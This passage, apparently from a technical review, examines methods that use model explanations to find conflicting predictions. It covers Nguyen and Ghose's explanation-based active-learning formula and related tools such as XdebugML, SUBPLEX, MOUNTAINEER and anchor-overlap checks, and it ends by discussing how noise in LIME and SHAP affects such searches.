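Two-feature explanations can't produce the example's similarity matrix A. The 1s on the diagonal mean that all three contribution vectors have length 1, so each similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and 0.8 to about 37 degrees. In a plane, the angle between the vectors for inputs 2 and 3 would have to be the sum or the difference of these angles, which gives a similarity of 0.13 or 0.99, not 0.3. The matrix is possible with three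 features. This error doesn't affect the method, but the example shows only the arithmetic of each step, not a complete case.

### What the formula reduces to

Nguyen and Ghose write the whole ranking as one matrix expression. The further simplification below and its consequences are original analysis, not results from their paper.

The conflict score adds up dot products that all involve the same vector, vᵢ, so that vector can come out of the sum:

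Cᵢ = vᵢ · (the sum of vⱼ over all sampled inputs with a different predicted label)

An input's conflict score therefore measures how well its reasons line up with the combined reasons for all the other labels, not how many close matches it has. In a sample of 200 explanations, an input with 150 weak similarities of 0.01 each gets a score of 1.5, the same as input 1 in the example, which has two strong similarities.

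The retrieval score simplifies in the same way. The formula multiplies every sampled input by its conflict score and adds up the results in a single vector, u:

u = C₁x₁ + C₂x₂ + …
W(p) = xₚ · u

In the example, u is (1.208, 3.505). However many conflicts the sample contains, the method ranks the whole pool along this one direction.

When a model has only two classes, both have the same total conflict score, because every conflict pairs one input from each class and adds the same similarity to both totals. In the example, input 1 has a score of 1.5, and the scores of inputs 2 and 3 also add up to 1.5. If the model labels 190 sampled reviews positive and 10 negative, and the total is above zero, the average negative review gets 19 times the weight of the average positive one. The method therefore gives more weight, on average, to inputs with the less often predicted label, whatever the explanations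 contain.

The paper leaves open whether to use own-class or common-class explanations, and this choice matters even more for the ranking than for a single pair. In a two-class model, switching between them reverses the sign of every conflict score, and therefore of u. This reverses the ranking of the pool, so the annotators get the inputs that would otherwise have come last.

The invented review classifier from earlier shows why the common-class convention makes sense. In that additive model, a word that occurs in two reviews has the same common-class attribution in both, so it adds the square of that attribution to the dot product, which can't be negative. Any two reviews that share an influential word therefore count as similar. Under the own-class convention, reviews with different labels never count as similar, so every conflict score is zero or negative, and the pool reviews that have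 the least in common with the conflicting ones rank highest. The choice is less clear-cut for models with interactions or more than two classes, but a developer who implements the formula should settle this first.

### What the ranking favours

A contribution vector with large entries produces large similarities, as the earlier comparison of dot product and cosine showed, and a pool input with large entries gets a large retrieval score. When the method represents text by the presence or absence of words, this favours long inputs, since they have more 1s. Scaling the vectors to length 1 before the retrieval step changes the retrieval scores in the example to 2.07, 2.26 and 1.83, which moves input 3 from first place to last.

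A less obvious problem is that the explanations have no direct effect on which features the retrieval step matches. They determine how much weight each sampled input gets, but after that the method compares the inputs themselves, including all the words that the model ignores. "The food was bad" and "The food was not bad" have a common-class similarity of 1.44 in the invented classifier, so each has a conflict score of 1.44. If these two are the whole sample, u gives a weight of 2.88 to each of "the", "food", "was" and "bad", and 1.44 to "not". The retrieval scores of some pool reviews are then:

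| Pool review | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| The service was not bad | 10.08 |
| The food was late | 8.64 |
| Not bad | 4.32 |
| Bad | 2.88 |

"The food was late" is unrelated to the conflict but scores twice as high as "Not bad". Matching the pool on contributions instead of words would avoid this, but would require explaining every pool input. A fix that takes less computation is to multiply each sampled input's features by the absolute values of their attributions before adding them to u, which removes words that have no effect on the model.

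Negative similarities cause another problem. Nguyen and Ghose describe pairs with different labels and different explanations as "not preferred" for retrieval, but in the formula these pairs also lower the conflict score. An input with a similarity of 2 to one differently labelled input and −2 to another has a conflict score of zero, the same as an input with no conflicts. If the second similarity is −3, the score is −1, and the method becomes less likely to retrieve pool inputs that resemble this one, even though it belongs to a strongly conflicting pair. Replacing negative similarities with zero before adding up the rows would prevent this. The vector-sum shortcut would no longer work, but 200 explanations make only 19,900 pairs, which a computer can process almost instantly.

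The formula also doesn't keep the batch varied. Copies of the same text get the same retrieval score, so if one is near the top, they all are. A single direction also can't represent two separate problems. Suppose the sample shows some conflicts over negation and others over prices, which contribute 10 and 6 to u along two different features. A pool input about negation scores 10 and one about prices scores 6. If the pool has 300 of each and the labelling budget is 200, all 200 labels go to negation, and the developer gets no examples of the price problem.

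Other active-learning strategies deal with this directly. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes diversity-based sampling, which chooses varied examples to cover the range of possible inputs and reduce redundancy among the labelled ones. *k-Volume* (2026) discusses CoreSet, which picks examples so that balls centred on them together cover the whole dataset. A developer could get some of the same benefit here by searching separately around each input with a high conflict score and limiting how many labels each search may use. Nguyen and Ghose hope to compare their strategy with others, including one for diverse batches.

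### Variants that use true labels

Different predictions with similar explanations are one sign of unintended behaviour. Nguyen and Ghose propose two others that start from the labelled training set. Both require an explanation method, such as LIME or SHAP, that can explain the score of any class, not just the predicted one.

The first variant looks for inputs that the model misclassifies even though the explanations for the predicted and true labels are similar. Nguyen and Ghose interpret this as a sign that the model has learned the wrong relation between features and labels. Because both explanations are of the same input, the variant's entries would go on the diagonal of their tables, which the original method ignores. Aᵢᵢ would hold the similarity between the two explanations of input i, and Bᵢᵢ would be 1 if the prediction is wrong.

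This variant can't work with two classes, at least if the model's scores are probabilities. The two classes then have exactly opposite explanations, so the dot product of those explanations is never above zero. The variant would therefore miss the paper's example of a sarcastic review if the classifier only distinguishes positive from negative. It makes more sense with several related classes. The word "superb" may raise the probability of both "positive" and "very positive", and a model that confuses those two classes could well have similar explanations for them.

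The second variant is the earlier search for inputs that have different true labels but similar explanations for those labels. Nguyen and Ghose treat these pairs much like ordinary conflicts, as a sign that the model may need more examples of the same kind. B would mark different true labels instead of different predictions, and A would compare the explanations for the true labels. The earlier warning about own-class explanations applies here too, because a model that handles exclusive-or perfectly predicts the true labels and so would produce many of these pairs.

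A sample taken from the training set may contain few wrong predictions, which affects the first variant most. A flexible model often fits its training examples closely, even if it makes many mistakes on new inputs. Developers could avoid this problem with cross-validation, training the model several times, each time leaving out part of the labelled data and predicting labels for that part. The paper doesn't report a test of either variant.

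### The experiment on film reviews

The paper's one experiment uses SST-5, a dataset of film-review sentences graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. A pre-trained network called the Universal Sentence Encoder turned each sentence into a list of numbers. A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, then learned to predict the grade from those numbers. The explanations came from Partition SHAP, a faster version of SHAP that assigns credit to groups of features before dividing it within each group.

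The model started with 100 labelled examples. Another 2,900 were in the pool, where each example's label was hidden until a strategy selected that example, and 2,000 more were used only for testing. In each round, Nguyen and Ghose explained 200 inputs and added 200 labels. They repeated the whole procedure four times.

They compared their method with random selection and two standard strategies. Entropy sampling picks inputs whose predicted probabilities are spread most evenly over the classes. Margin sampling picks inputs with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes. The two can disagree. Suppose there are five classes, and one input has probabilities of 0.45, 0.44, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.03, while another has 0.24 for one class and 0.19 for each of the others. Margin sampling would choose the first input, because its margin is 0.01 rather than 0.05. Entropy sampling would choose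 the second, because its probabilities are spread much more evenly.

The measure of success was macro-F1. For each class, the F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's members that the model finds). A class with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.4 has an F1 score of 0.44. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one.

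Nguyen and Ghose report the results as a graph, without a table of scores. They write that the explanation-based strategy did better than the standard ones, reaching higher scores within the first few rounds and then levelling off. Neither entropy nor margin sampling was significantly better than random selection. They don't quantify the advantage in the text, and they call the results initial.

An early lead is the benefit that matters in practice, since the purpose of active learning is to get a good model from few labels. It is also the only benefit this experiment could show, because at 200 labels per round any strategy would use up the pool in 15 rounds, after which all strategies would have the same training data.

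### Other possible reasons for the lead

The experiment compares complete strategies, so it can't show that the explanations caused the difference. The most useful missing comparison would keep the label differences in B but remove the explanations by setting every similarity in A to 1. An input's conflict score would then be the number of sampled inputs with a different predicted label.

Even that crude score could raise macro-F1. Suppose the model labels 120 of the 200 sampled inputs "positive" and 10 "very negative". Each positive input then has 80 inputs with a different label, and each very negative one has 190. The positive inputs would together have 12 times the weight of the very negative ones if every input counted equally, but they have only about 5 times the weight with the crude score. The retrieval step would therefore give more weight to examples that look very negative, and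 extra examples of a rare class can improve its F1 score, which counts for a fifth of macro-F1. So a strategy like this might beat random selection even if it used no explanations.

Two more comparisons would test the remaining parts of the method separately. Calculating A from the inputs alone, without their attributions, would test whether explanations add anything to ordinary text similarity. Giving every sampled input a conflict score of 1 would test the retrieval step by itself, which might help a model that starts with 100 examples just by favoring long or typical sentences. If all three simplified versions matched the full method, the explanations would not be improving the results.

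The method also benefited from tuning that its competitors didn't get. An optimisation program searched for the SHAP settings that led to the lowest error on labelled validation data. It varied the maximum number of predictions that SHAP could use for one explanation and the maximum number in a single call to the model. Different settings can produce different explanations, and therefore different batches, and finding out which batch produces the best model requires labels for all of them. A simulation already has these labels, but a company that tried ten settings might have to pay for up to 2,000 labels to choose a batch of 200. The paper doesn't say how many settings the program tried or how the experiment accounted for the extra labels. If the program did compare several labelled batches, random selection should also have been allowed to draw several and keep the best.

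The standard strategies may also have been at a disadvantage, because entropy and margin sampling depend on predicted probabilities, and a support vector machine's raw scores are not probabilities. The 2023 paper doesn't mention calibration, which adjusts scores to match how often predictions are right. In a later paper, *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, the same two researchers (Ghose and Nguyen, 2024) insist that models in such comparisons need calibration and note that many studies omit it.

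Four runs on one dataset measure how much the results vary with the procedure's random choices, but not how well the method would work on other texts. SST-5 is also unusual because its classes form a scale. "Positive" and "very positive" reviews share many of their reasons, so a search for similar explanations with different labels may mostly find neighbouring grades. Extra examples could help the model distinguish these grades, but human annotators are also most likely to hesitate between them.

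The small pool may also have hidden the lack of variety. A batch of 200 is about 7% of 2,900 inputs, so it has to include some moderately ranked ones. From a pool of a million, the same batch would be the top 0.02%, and those inputs could be far more alike. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the large deployed systems that Nguyen and Ghose have in mind.

No developer took part, either. The formula replaces a person who reads explanations, notices something odd and looks for more cases like it. It is better than a person in one respect, because it compares all 19,900 pairs, which nobody would do by hand. But a person reading the sarcastic restaurant review would recognize the sarcasm and search for other sarcastic reviews, while the formula would match its words. Nguyen and Ghose consider dot-product retrieval a reasonable approximation of the developer's role but acknowledge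 that only user studies can confirm this.

### Later work on the method

Nguyen and Ghose last revised the paper in April 2024, and its only experiment is still the one on SST-5. They planned to run user studies, to test more classifiers, datasets and strategies, and to have a program learn a selection strategy by adjusting the formula itself. They do not appear to have published results from any of these for this method. Other researchers have used explanations to choose examples in different ways. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, for example, Younesian et al. (2026) select the graphs whose explanations are most uncertain and ask experts to correct those explanations.

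The closest follow-up is the 2024 paper by Ghose and Nguyen, a large comparison of active-learning strategies for text. It mentions the explanation-based 2023 method once, in an appendix, as similar to contrastive active learning. The contrastive strategy looks for inputs whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of their nearest neighbours. The comparison includes this strategy but not the 2023 method, and SST-5 is not among its five datasets.

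Ghose and Nguyen's comparison does include the same combination of a linear support vector machine and the Universal Sentence Encoder. With that combination, the four strategies they tested did worse than random selection about 62% of the time, and on average they lowered macro-F1 by 0.64% relative to random selection. These figures make the 2023 lead more surprising, and because that lead comes from four runs, it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Ghose and Nguyen have released the software for their comparison, so a natural next test would be to add the explanation-based method and a version of it without explanations.

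## Finding conflicts through neighbours, clusters, rules and concepts

Nguyen and Ghose's formula adds up all of an input's conflicts, so it can rank a pool of examples but doesn't show a developer which two inputs to read side by side. To find such a pair more directly, a developer can take one explained input and search for the most similar explanation among inputs with a different predicted label. Researchers have built tools that organise explanations by neighbours, clusters, rules or concepts, mostly for other purposes, such as tracing a mistake to its training data or comparing explanation methods. To find conflicting pairs, these tools usually need to consider predicted labels as well. The closest is a test for contradictory rules, which checks for opposite predictions but doesn't require the rules to be similar.

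### Neighbours with similar attributions

A developer can treat each attribution as a point in space and look for the points nearest to it. Rasouli and Yu, in *Explainable Debugger for Black-box Machine Learning Models*, use this kind of search in XdebugML, a debugging tool for tabular data. The tool starts from a training example that the model misclassifies and tries to find the other training examples responsible for the mistake. It works in five steps:

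1. Explain. The tool estimates Shapley values for every training example and keeps the attributions for whichever class the model predicted.
2. Index. It stores these attributions in a structure that can quickly find the closest ones to any given list.
3. Retrieve. The developer picks a misclassified example, and the tool returns the K training examples with the nearest attributions.
4. Select. K can be in the thousands, so a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate sets, picks a handful of neighbours with large and varied attributions.
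5. Describe. A separate explanation method writes an if-then rule for each selected neighbour, and plots show how each feature affects predictions across the whole neighbourhood.

After changing the data or the model, the developer has to rebuild the index, because the attributions will probably have changed too.

Rasouli and Yu demonstrate the tool on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They show one misclassified person and ten selected neighbours. The model predicted a low income for all 11, so this set has no conflicting pairs, but six of them actually had high incomes. Two of the 11 are husbands with a high-school education. The main difference between their rules is that one adds a limit on weekly working hours, yet only one of the men earned more than $50,000. Pairs like this fit the variant Nguyen and Ghose propose for labelled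 data, which compares inputs with different true labels.

### Testing the neighbours by flipping their labels

Rasouli and Yu tested whether the retrieved neighbours really influence the prediction. They swapped the neighbours' labels in the training data, retrained the model with the same settings and random seed, and checked whether the prediction for the misclassified example changed. For comparison, they did the same with neighbours chosen by feature values and by predicted probabilities. The value of K was 2,000 for Adult, 200 for German credit (a dataset of loan applicants) and 500 for COMPAS (a dataset on reoffending). The figures below are the rates at which the prediction changed:

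| Dataset | Model | Neighbours by attributions | By feature values | By probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gradient boosting | 0.975 | 0.548 | 0.195 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.334 | 0.209 | 0.077 |
| Adult | Neural network | 0.830 | 0.690 | 0.349 |
| German credit | Gradient boosting | 0.933 | 0.742 | 0.163 |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 0.990 | 0.755 | 0.254 |
| German credit | Neural network | 0.874 | 0.773 | 0.191 |
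| COMPAS | Gradient boosting | 0.924 | 0.625 | 0.179 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.726 | 0.472 | 0.106 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.898 | 0.819 | 0.223 |

Attributions had the highest rate in all nine rows, although their lead over feature values was sometimes modest. The test also makes very large changes to the training data. On German credit, 200 neighbours make up a quarter of the training set. The test therefore shows that the neighbourhood as a whole matters, but gives little evidence about any single neighbour.

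The attribution neighbours may also do better on this test partly because their labels are more uniform. Rasouli and Yu note that most neighbours share the studied example's prediction. If the model predicts a low income for all 2,000 neighbours and is right about 1,800 of them, swapping the labels leaves 1,800 examples labelled "high" and 200 labelled "low", which pushes the retrained model strongly towards "high". If a neighbourhood based on feature values starts with 1,300 low incomes and 700 high ones, the swap leaves 1,300 "high" and 700 "low", which pushes the model much less.

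The low rates for probability neighbours suggest that a shared prediction isn't enough on its own, since inputs with nearly equal probabilities usually have the same predicted label. But this evidence is limited, because misclassified examples are often near the threshold, where even these neighbours may have different predicted labels. A fairer comparison would consider only examples with the same prediction as the studied one and choose the nearest by feature values. Rasouli and Yu don't make this comparison, so it's unclear how much of the advantage comes from the attributions themselves.

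XdebugML's use of own-class explanations makes shared predictions even more likely. Suppose the attributions explain probabilities and the average probability of a high income is 0.25, which is close to the share of high earners in Adult. If the model predicts a high income for someone, the probability of that class is between 0.5 and 1, so the attributions add up to between 0.25 and 0.75. If it predicts a low income, the base value is 0.75 and the attributions add up to between −0.25 and 0.25. The two ranges meet only at 0.25, so two people with different predictions could have nearly identical attributions only if the high-income prediction were right at the threshold and the model were almost certain of the low-income one.

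### Searching only among the other labels

Common-class explanations have a similar effect if they are additive. When the threshold is 0.5 and an input's score is 0.9, every input within an L1 distance of 0.4 must have the same label. An ordinary search for the 20 nearest neighbours may therefore return only inputs with that label, even if many inputs with other labels are slightly further away.

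A developer can find conflicts by grouping the explained inputs by predicted label and searching only the groups whose label differs from that of the studied input. The closest match is the studied input's nearest unlike neighbour, with distance measured between explanations instead of input features. With this small change, a tool like XdebugML can search directly for conflicting pairs, provided it also switches to common-class explanations.

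The search always returns a neighbour, even if it is far away, so it needs a cutoff. One option adapts the trust score of Jiang and colleagues. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes this score as the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. If an input's nearest unlike neighbour is 0.12 away and its nearest neighbour with the same label is 0.10 away, the ratio is 1.2, and the pair is worth examining. If the distances are 0.50 and 0.10, the ratio is 5, and the unlike neighbour is probably not similar enough to indicate a conflict.

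Comparing every pair of explanations directly is manageable for ten thousand explanations, which make about 50 million pairs, but a million make about 500 billion. XdebugML uses a KD tree, an index that repeatedly divides the space in two so that a search can skip most of it. KD trees work with Euclidean and L1 distance but not directly with Nguyen and Ghose's dot product, under which an explanation may not be the best match for itself. They can handle cosine similarity if the developer first scales every attribution to length 1, because the nearest explanation by Euclidean distance is then also the one with the highest cosine. With thousands of word features, though, a KD tree may save little time.

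### Neighbours of fraud alerts

Weerts and colleagues tested whether neighbours can help people judge a prediction. In their setting, a model flags suspicious transactions at a bank and fraud analysts check the alerts. SHAP explanations alone had not improved decisions in their earlier study, so they added similar past cases whose true class was known. Their tool shows these cases on a two-dimensional plot, placing more similar cases closer together and colouring each by its true class.

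The usefulness of the plot depends on what counts as similar. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that first checks whether a transaction exceeds $10,000. Two transactions that are identical except for their amounts may fall on different sides of this check, and the model may then use completely different reasons for each. The two are close by feature values but far apart by explanation. The researchers compared four distances, all Euclidean:

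- the distance between feature values
- the distance between SHAP values
- the distance between feature values, with more weight on features that matter to the model overall
- the distance between feature values, with more weight on features that matter to the studied prediction.

Weerts and colleagues simulated an analyst instead of asking real analysts to process the alerts. The simulated analyst's confidence in an alert is the share of frauds among the alert's neighbours, with each neighbour weighted by one divided by its distance. For example, if an alert has a legitimate transaction at a distance of 0.1 and three frauds at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the weights are 10, 5, 5 and 2. The analyst's confidence is then 12/22, or about 0.55, while a simple count would give 0.75. They compared how well this confidence and the model's own confidence score ranked true positives above false alarms, using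 random forests and varying the number of neighbours from 1 to 500.

On three of the four datasets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank, the distance between SHAP values worked best both for finding neighbours and for weighting them. On Churn, distances based on feature values did better. On Adult, even the best distance ranked alerts worse on average than the model's confidence did, and beat it only for a narrow range of neighbour counts. On the fraud data and one other dataset, the simulated analyst typically needed at least 20 neighbours to do better than the model. This is a reason for caution about conflicting pairs, which rely on a single neighbour.

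Four analysts who tried the tool rated its usefulness 5.64 out of 7 on average. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions with it.

The plot would show conflicting pairs if it also used a different marker shape for each predicted label. It colours transactions by true class, so legitimate neighbours look the same whether or not the model flagged them. Every alert is a predicted fraud. If the model also flagged a legitimate neighbour, that neighbour is an earlier false alarm, which suggests that the model's reasons are unreliable in such cases. If the model let the neighbour through, the two transactions are a conflicting pair, and the analyst should ask why the model predicted different labels for them.

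### Clusters with mixed predictions

Clustering divides all the explanations into groups, so a developer can look for whole groups of conflicts instead of checking one input at a time. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) presents a visual tool that clusters attributions. The tool first applies principal component analysis, which compresses long lists of numbers while keeping most of their variation. It then uses k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k cluster centres and adjusts the centres until the groups stop changing. Bar charts show the average attribution of each feature in each cluster. Users can split off new clusters and export selected cases to a programming notebook.

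A developer could flag clusters with mixed predictions by counting the predicted labels in each. A cluster with p positive and n negative predictions has p × n pairs with different labels. In a cluster of 50 inputs, a 48–2 split gives 96 such pairs out of 1,225, or about 8%, and an even split gives 625, or 51%. The even split has more possible conflicts, but the 48–2 split may be easier to investigate because one person can read both exceptions and compare them with their closest neighbours.

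The number of mixed clusters depends on how many clusters are used, since a single cluster containing the whole dataset would be mixed for any useful classifier. A sensible approach is to start with broad clusters, increase their number and see which groups stay mixed. Even then, two inputs in the same cluster can be far apart, and a cluster boundary can separate a close pair. Clusters are therefore better for narrowing the search than for confirming a conflict. The final step should still be a search for nearest unlike neighbours, both inside the cluster and just beyond it.

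A test by Chan and colleagues shows how a mixed cluster can be harmless. They created 10,000 points with two features, A and B. The class depended only on A for half of the points and only on B for the other half. They explained a random forest's predictions with LIME and wanted the clustering to separate the two halves. Each half contains both classes, so a perfect result would be two mixed clusters, even though the random forest was 99.95% accurate on test data. These clusters would correctly group points by the feature that determined their class, but they wouldn't show whether the model can tell the classes apart.

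In the same test, Chan and colleagues added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random noise to the explanations. Clustering became much less accurate without compression but lost little accuracy with it. However, compression can also remove a rare but decisive feature. If "not" has a large attribution in only a few reviews, it contributes little to the overall variation, and the compressed explanations of "bad" and "not bad" may become nearly identical.

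Removing clusters with no large attributions could also hide conflicts. In a case study on credit applications, an expert removed one such cluster as noise. This may be reasonable when looking for the main reasons behind a model's decisions, but it could discard the most useful cases in a search for conflicts. With an additive method, inputs with small attributions have scores near the base value, and if the base value is close to the decision threshold, minor differences decide their labels.

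The expert also retrained a model after adding meaningless random features. These features had relatively high attributions in clusters without clear reasons for their predictions. A mixed cluster like this would be a good candidate for real model confusion, because the features that separate its labels carry no information.

### Graphs of explanations

*MOUNTAINEER* (Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2024) links clusters of inputs into a graph. It uses Mapper, an algorithm that summarises the shape of a large set of points. Mapper divides the inputs into overlapping ranges of predicted probability, such as 0.40 to 0.55 and 0.50 to 0.65. Within each range, it clusters inputs with similar attributions, and each cluster becomes a node. An edge connects any two nodes that share inputs, which can happen where ranges overlap.

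The tool is meant for comparing explanation methods, and it tends to separate conflicting pairs. Two inputs with matching explanations but probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 will usually be in different nodes, because Mapper divides the inputs by probability before it compares their attributions. Only nodes whose probability range includes the classification threshold can contain both predicted labels.

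This loses little for complete common-class attributions, since a small L1 distance already requires similar probabilities. It loses more for LIME, truncated explanations and cosine similarity, which can all match inputs with very different scores. A developer could adapt the tool by comparing the average attributions of nodes on opposite sides of the threshold, or by dividing the inputs according to something other than predicted probability, such as the size of the largest attribution.

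In a case study, Solunke and colleagues used a dataset of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit and applied seven explanation methods to a neural network that predicts whether an applicant will repay. Five methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, produced graphs that looked like a simple line, and they agreed on the four most important features. The other two methods produced graphs with holes. Both are based on gradients, which measure how much the score responds to small changes in a feature.

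In the graph for the plainer gradient method, the applicants on one side of the hole had made a recent credit inquiry, which was the most important feature in their explanations. On the other side, the last inquiry was longer ago and had little importance. Both sides of a hole cover similar predicted probabilities, so a hole marks inputs with similar predictions and different explanations. This is roughly the reverse of a conflicting pair, and it may only mean that the model uses a feature when it is relevant.

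### Rules that contradict each other

An anchor is a condition meant to be sufficient for a prediction. The anchor for a rejected loan application might be "income below $20,000 and an earlier default", meaning the model will almost always reject applicants who meet both conditions, whatever their other features. Unlike an attribution, an anchor also applies to other inputs, so two anchors can contradict each other.

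In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) searched for such contradictions, a problem that the creators of anchors had left open. They call it a negative overlap when two rules with different predictions can both apply to the same input. To find overlaps, they used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If one rule requires a weight above 90 and another a weight below 85, the solver finds that no input can satisfy both.

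They repeated the original anchor experiments on three datasets about income, reoffending and loan repayment. For each dataset, they trained boosted trees, a random forest, a logistic regression and a neural network, generated anchors for the validation inputs, and checked every pair with opposite predictions for overlap. All 12 combinations of dataset and model had overlapping pairs, with counts ranging from 54 to 3,212. The share of opposite-prediction pairs that overlapped ranged from 0.25% for the random forest on reoffending to 9.38% for the logistic regression on loans.

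Siala and colleagues observe that more accurate models tended to have fewer overlaps. On the loan data, however, logistic regression had the most overlaps (9.38%) and the random forest had 1.18%, although their test accuracies were almost the same (83.5% and 83.6%). A high overlap rate may come from how anchors describe a particular kind of model as well as from the model's mistakes.

An overlap shows that at least one of the two anchors fails somewhere. Suppose that under one anchor, a high-school education and a working week of at most 40 hours are enough to predict low income, and under another, marriage and a large capital gain are enough to predict high income. A person could meet all four conditions, but the model can give that person only one label. This doesn't refute either anchor, because anchors allow some exceptions. The data also may not contain such a person. The solver's background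 rules ensure that conditions on the same feature are consistent, but they don't exclude unlikely combinations of different features.

The two people whose predictions produced these anchors are not a conflicting pair either, since their anchors have no conditions in common. Conversely, similar anchors with opposite predictions may not overlap. The anchors "married, high-school education, at most 40 hours" and "married, high-school education, more than 40 hours" share two of their four distinct conditions, but nobody can satisfy both anchors. The difference in hours also shows what decided the two cases, so the pair may need no further investigation.

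A rule-based search for conflicting pairs would therefore look for anchors that share most or all of their conditions but have opposite predictions. Identical anchors are the clearest case, because they omit whatever led the model to predict different labels. When anchors overlap only partly, the developer can start by reading real inputs that meet both sets of conditions.

Overlaps are also common in rule-based models. Siala and colleagues found that, among rule pairs with different predictions, about half overlapped on average in rule sets from the Orange software library, and 99% did in those from the Boomer library. Average test accuracy was 71% for Orange and 95% for Boomer, though on different datasets. Boomer is designed to combine many overlapping rules to make its predictions more accurate, so contradictory rules alone are weak evidence of model confusion.

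### Concepts in images

Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel fails when the same object appears in different places. Concept-based methods avoid this by describing a prediction in terms of recognisable parts or patterns, such as ears, wheels or grass. If an explanation gives each concept's contribution to the score as a number, these numbers are an attribution with concepts as features, and the usual search for nearest unlike neighbours works on them. But the explanations of both images must use the same list of concepts. If a method extracts a separate list for each class, the developer first has to work out which concepts correspond.

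Existing work on concepts and confusion mostly compares classes, not pairs of images. In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) studied models that can assign several labels to one image. They trained two networks, ResNet50 and VGG-16, on the 20 most frequent labels in MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. From each training run they kept one version that performed well and one that performed poorly.

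They measured the distinctiveness of two concepts as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their internal representations. For the label "person", the well-performing ResNet50 had a distinctiveness of 0.76 and a confusion score of 0.09, while the poor version had 0.48 and 0.26. VGG-16 had similar results, with 0.71 and 0.12 for the good version and 0.43 and 0.28 for the poor one.

Amjad and colleagues conclude that more distinct concepts reduce confusion, but their comparison shows only that the two are correlated in these models. The good version of ResNet50 is about 83% accurate and the poor version about 58%, so better training could have independently made the concepts more distinct and reduced the confusion. Confusion also has a looser meaning when several labels can be correct. About 70% of the pictures with a car also contain a person, so a model that associates the two may have learned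 a real pattern in the data.

The study is more useful for showing where a search for pairs could start. Amjad and colleagues use the term "environmental concept" when an explanation depends on the object's surroundings instead of the object itself. In one test, a ResNet50 model for railway scenes was about 96% accurate, but its explanations for "person" relied heavily on platforms and staircases. A developer could look for two scenes where the platform is prominent in both explanations but the model predicts "person" in only one. Comparing them would show whether the model used the person or some other background detail.

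Concept prototypes can help find predictions made for unusual reasons. A prototype is a typical set of concept contributions for a class, such as the average over its images. Suppose a model usually recognises wolves by their muzzles and ears. If it labels an image "wolf" mainly because of snow, the explanation is far from the wolf prototype. This check compares one image at a time with a prototype, so it doesn't find conflicting pairs. The developer could find one by then searching for images with other predicted labels that also have a high contribution from snow.

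### Shared evidence within one image

Deliberative explanations identify a related conflict within a single image. Wang and Vasconcelos introduced them in *Deliberative Explanations* (2019) to show which parts of an image make a network's prediction uncertain. Each explanation is a list of "insecurities", their term for an image region together with the two classes between which it is ambiguous.

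The method combines attributions for different classes with an estimate of how difficult the image is to classify. A simplified calculation shows the role of the attributions. Suppose a photograph of a seabird has these values:

| Region | Attribution for "gull" | Attribution for "tern" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Wings | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Background | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.00 |

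The wings are the strongest evidence for "gull", so an ordinary explanation of that prediction would highlight them. The beak has the highest product because it supports both classes equally, which makes it the most ambiguous region.

Deliberative explanations resemble Nguyen and Ghose's first variant, which compares the explanations for the predicted and true labels of a misclassified input. But they don't need the true label, and they point to a region of the input instead of giving one similarity value for all of it. Both methods suit models with several related classes, and neither works with only two classes if the scores are probabilities.

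To get from one ambiguous image to a conflicting pair, a developer could collect the images in which the beak is ambiguous between "gull" and "tern" and divide them by predicted label. The closest matches across the two groups are pairs with similar beaks but different predictions. People who know birds can then check whether the beak is uninformative for these species or the network fails to use a detail that would tell them apart.

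## When the explanation method causes false alarms or misses

Every search for conflicting pairs compares explanations, so an error that makes two explanations look alike causes a false alarm, and one that makes them look different hides a real conflict. Both can happen with popular explanation methods at their usual settings.

### Random sampling

LIME and many versions of SHAP estimate their feature scores from random samples, so a second run on the same input gives different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a model confidently rejects. One SHAP run lists her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons. Another run for the same model and applicant lists her savings, checking account and credit history. If a second applicant's explanation also starts with savings and credit history,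 the two applicants' explanations look similar only when the second run is used for the first applicant.

Each run in the experiments drew a new sample of 100 background cases, which SHAP uses to fill in the features it treats as unknown. The rankings also changed when the model was very sure of its prediction, so a developer can't avoid these changes by ignoring borderline cases.

Noise usually increases the distance between explanations. Suppose two inputs just on either side of the threshold have nearly the same true attributions for 100 features, and each estimated attribution has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The errors alone produce an average L1 distance of about 1.13. A search with a cutoff of 0.2 would miss the pair, and the developer would have to average about 32 runs per input to bring that distance down to the cutoff.

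LIME tends to be noisier. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeatedly explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people in the Adult income data. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, although the two methods had different computing budgets. Rerunning LIME changed the order of the features more than replacing exact ages with a few broad age groups did.

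Noise can also cause false alarms, for example by hiding a small attribution that decided the label. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses explanations to detect changes in incoming data. It warns that LIME can cause both false positives and false negatives because it depends on how it defines an input's neighbourhood.

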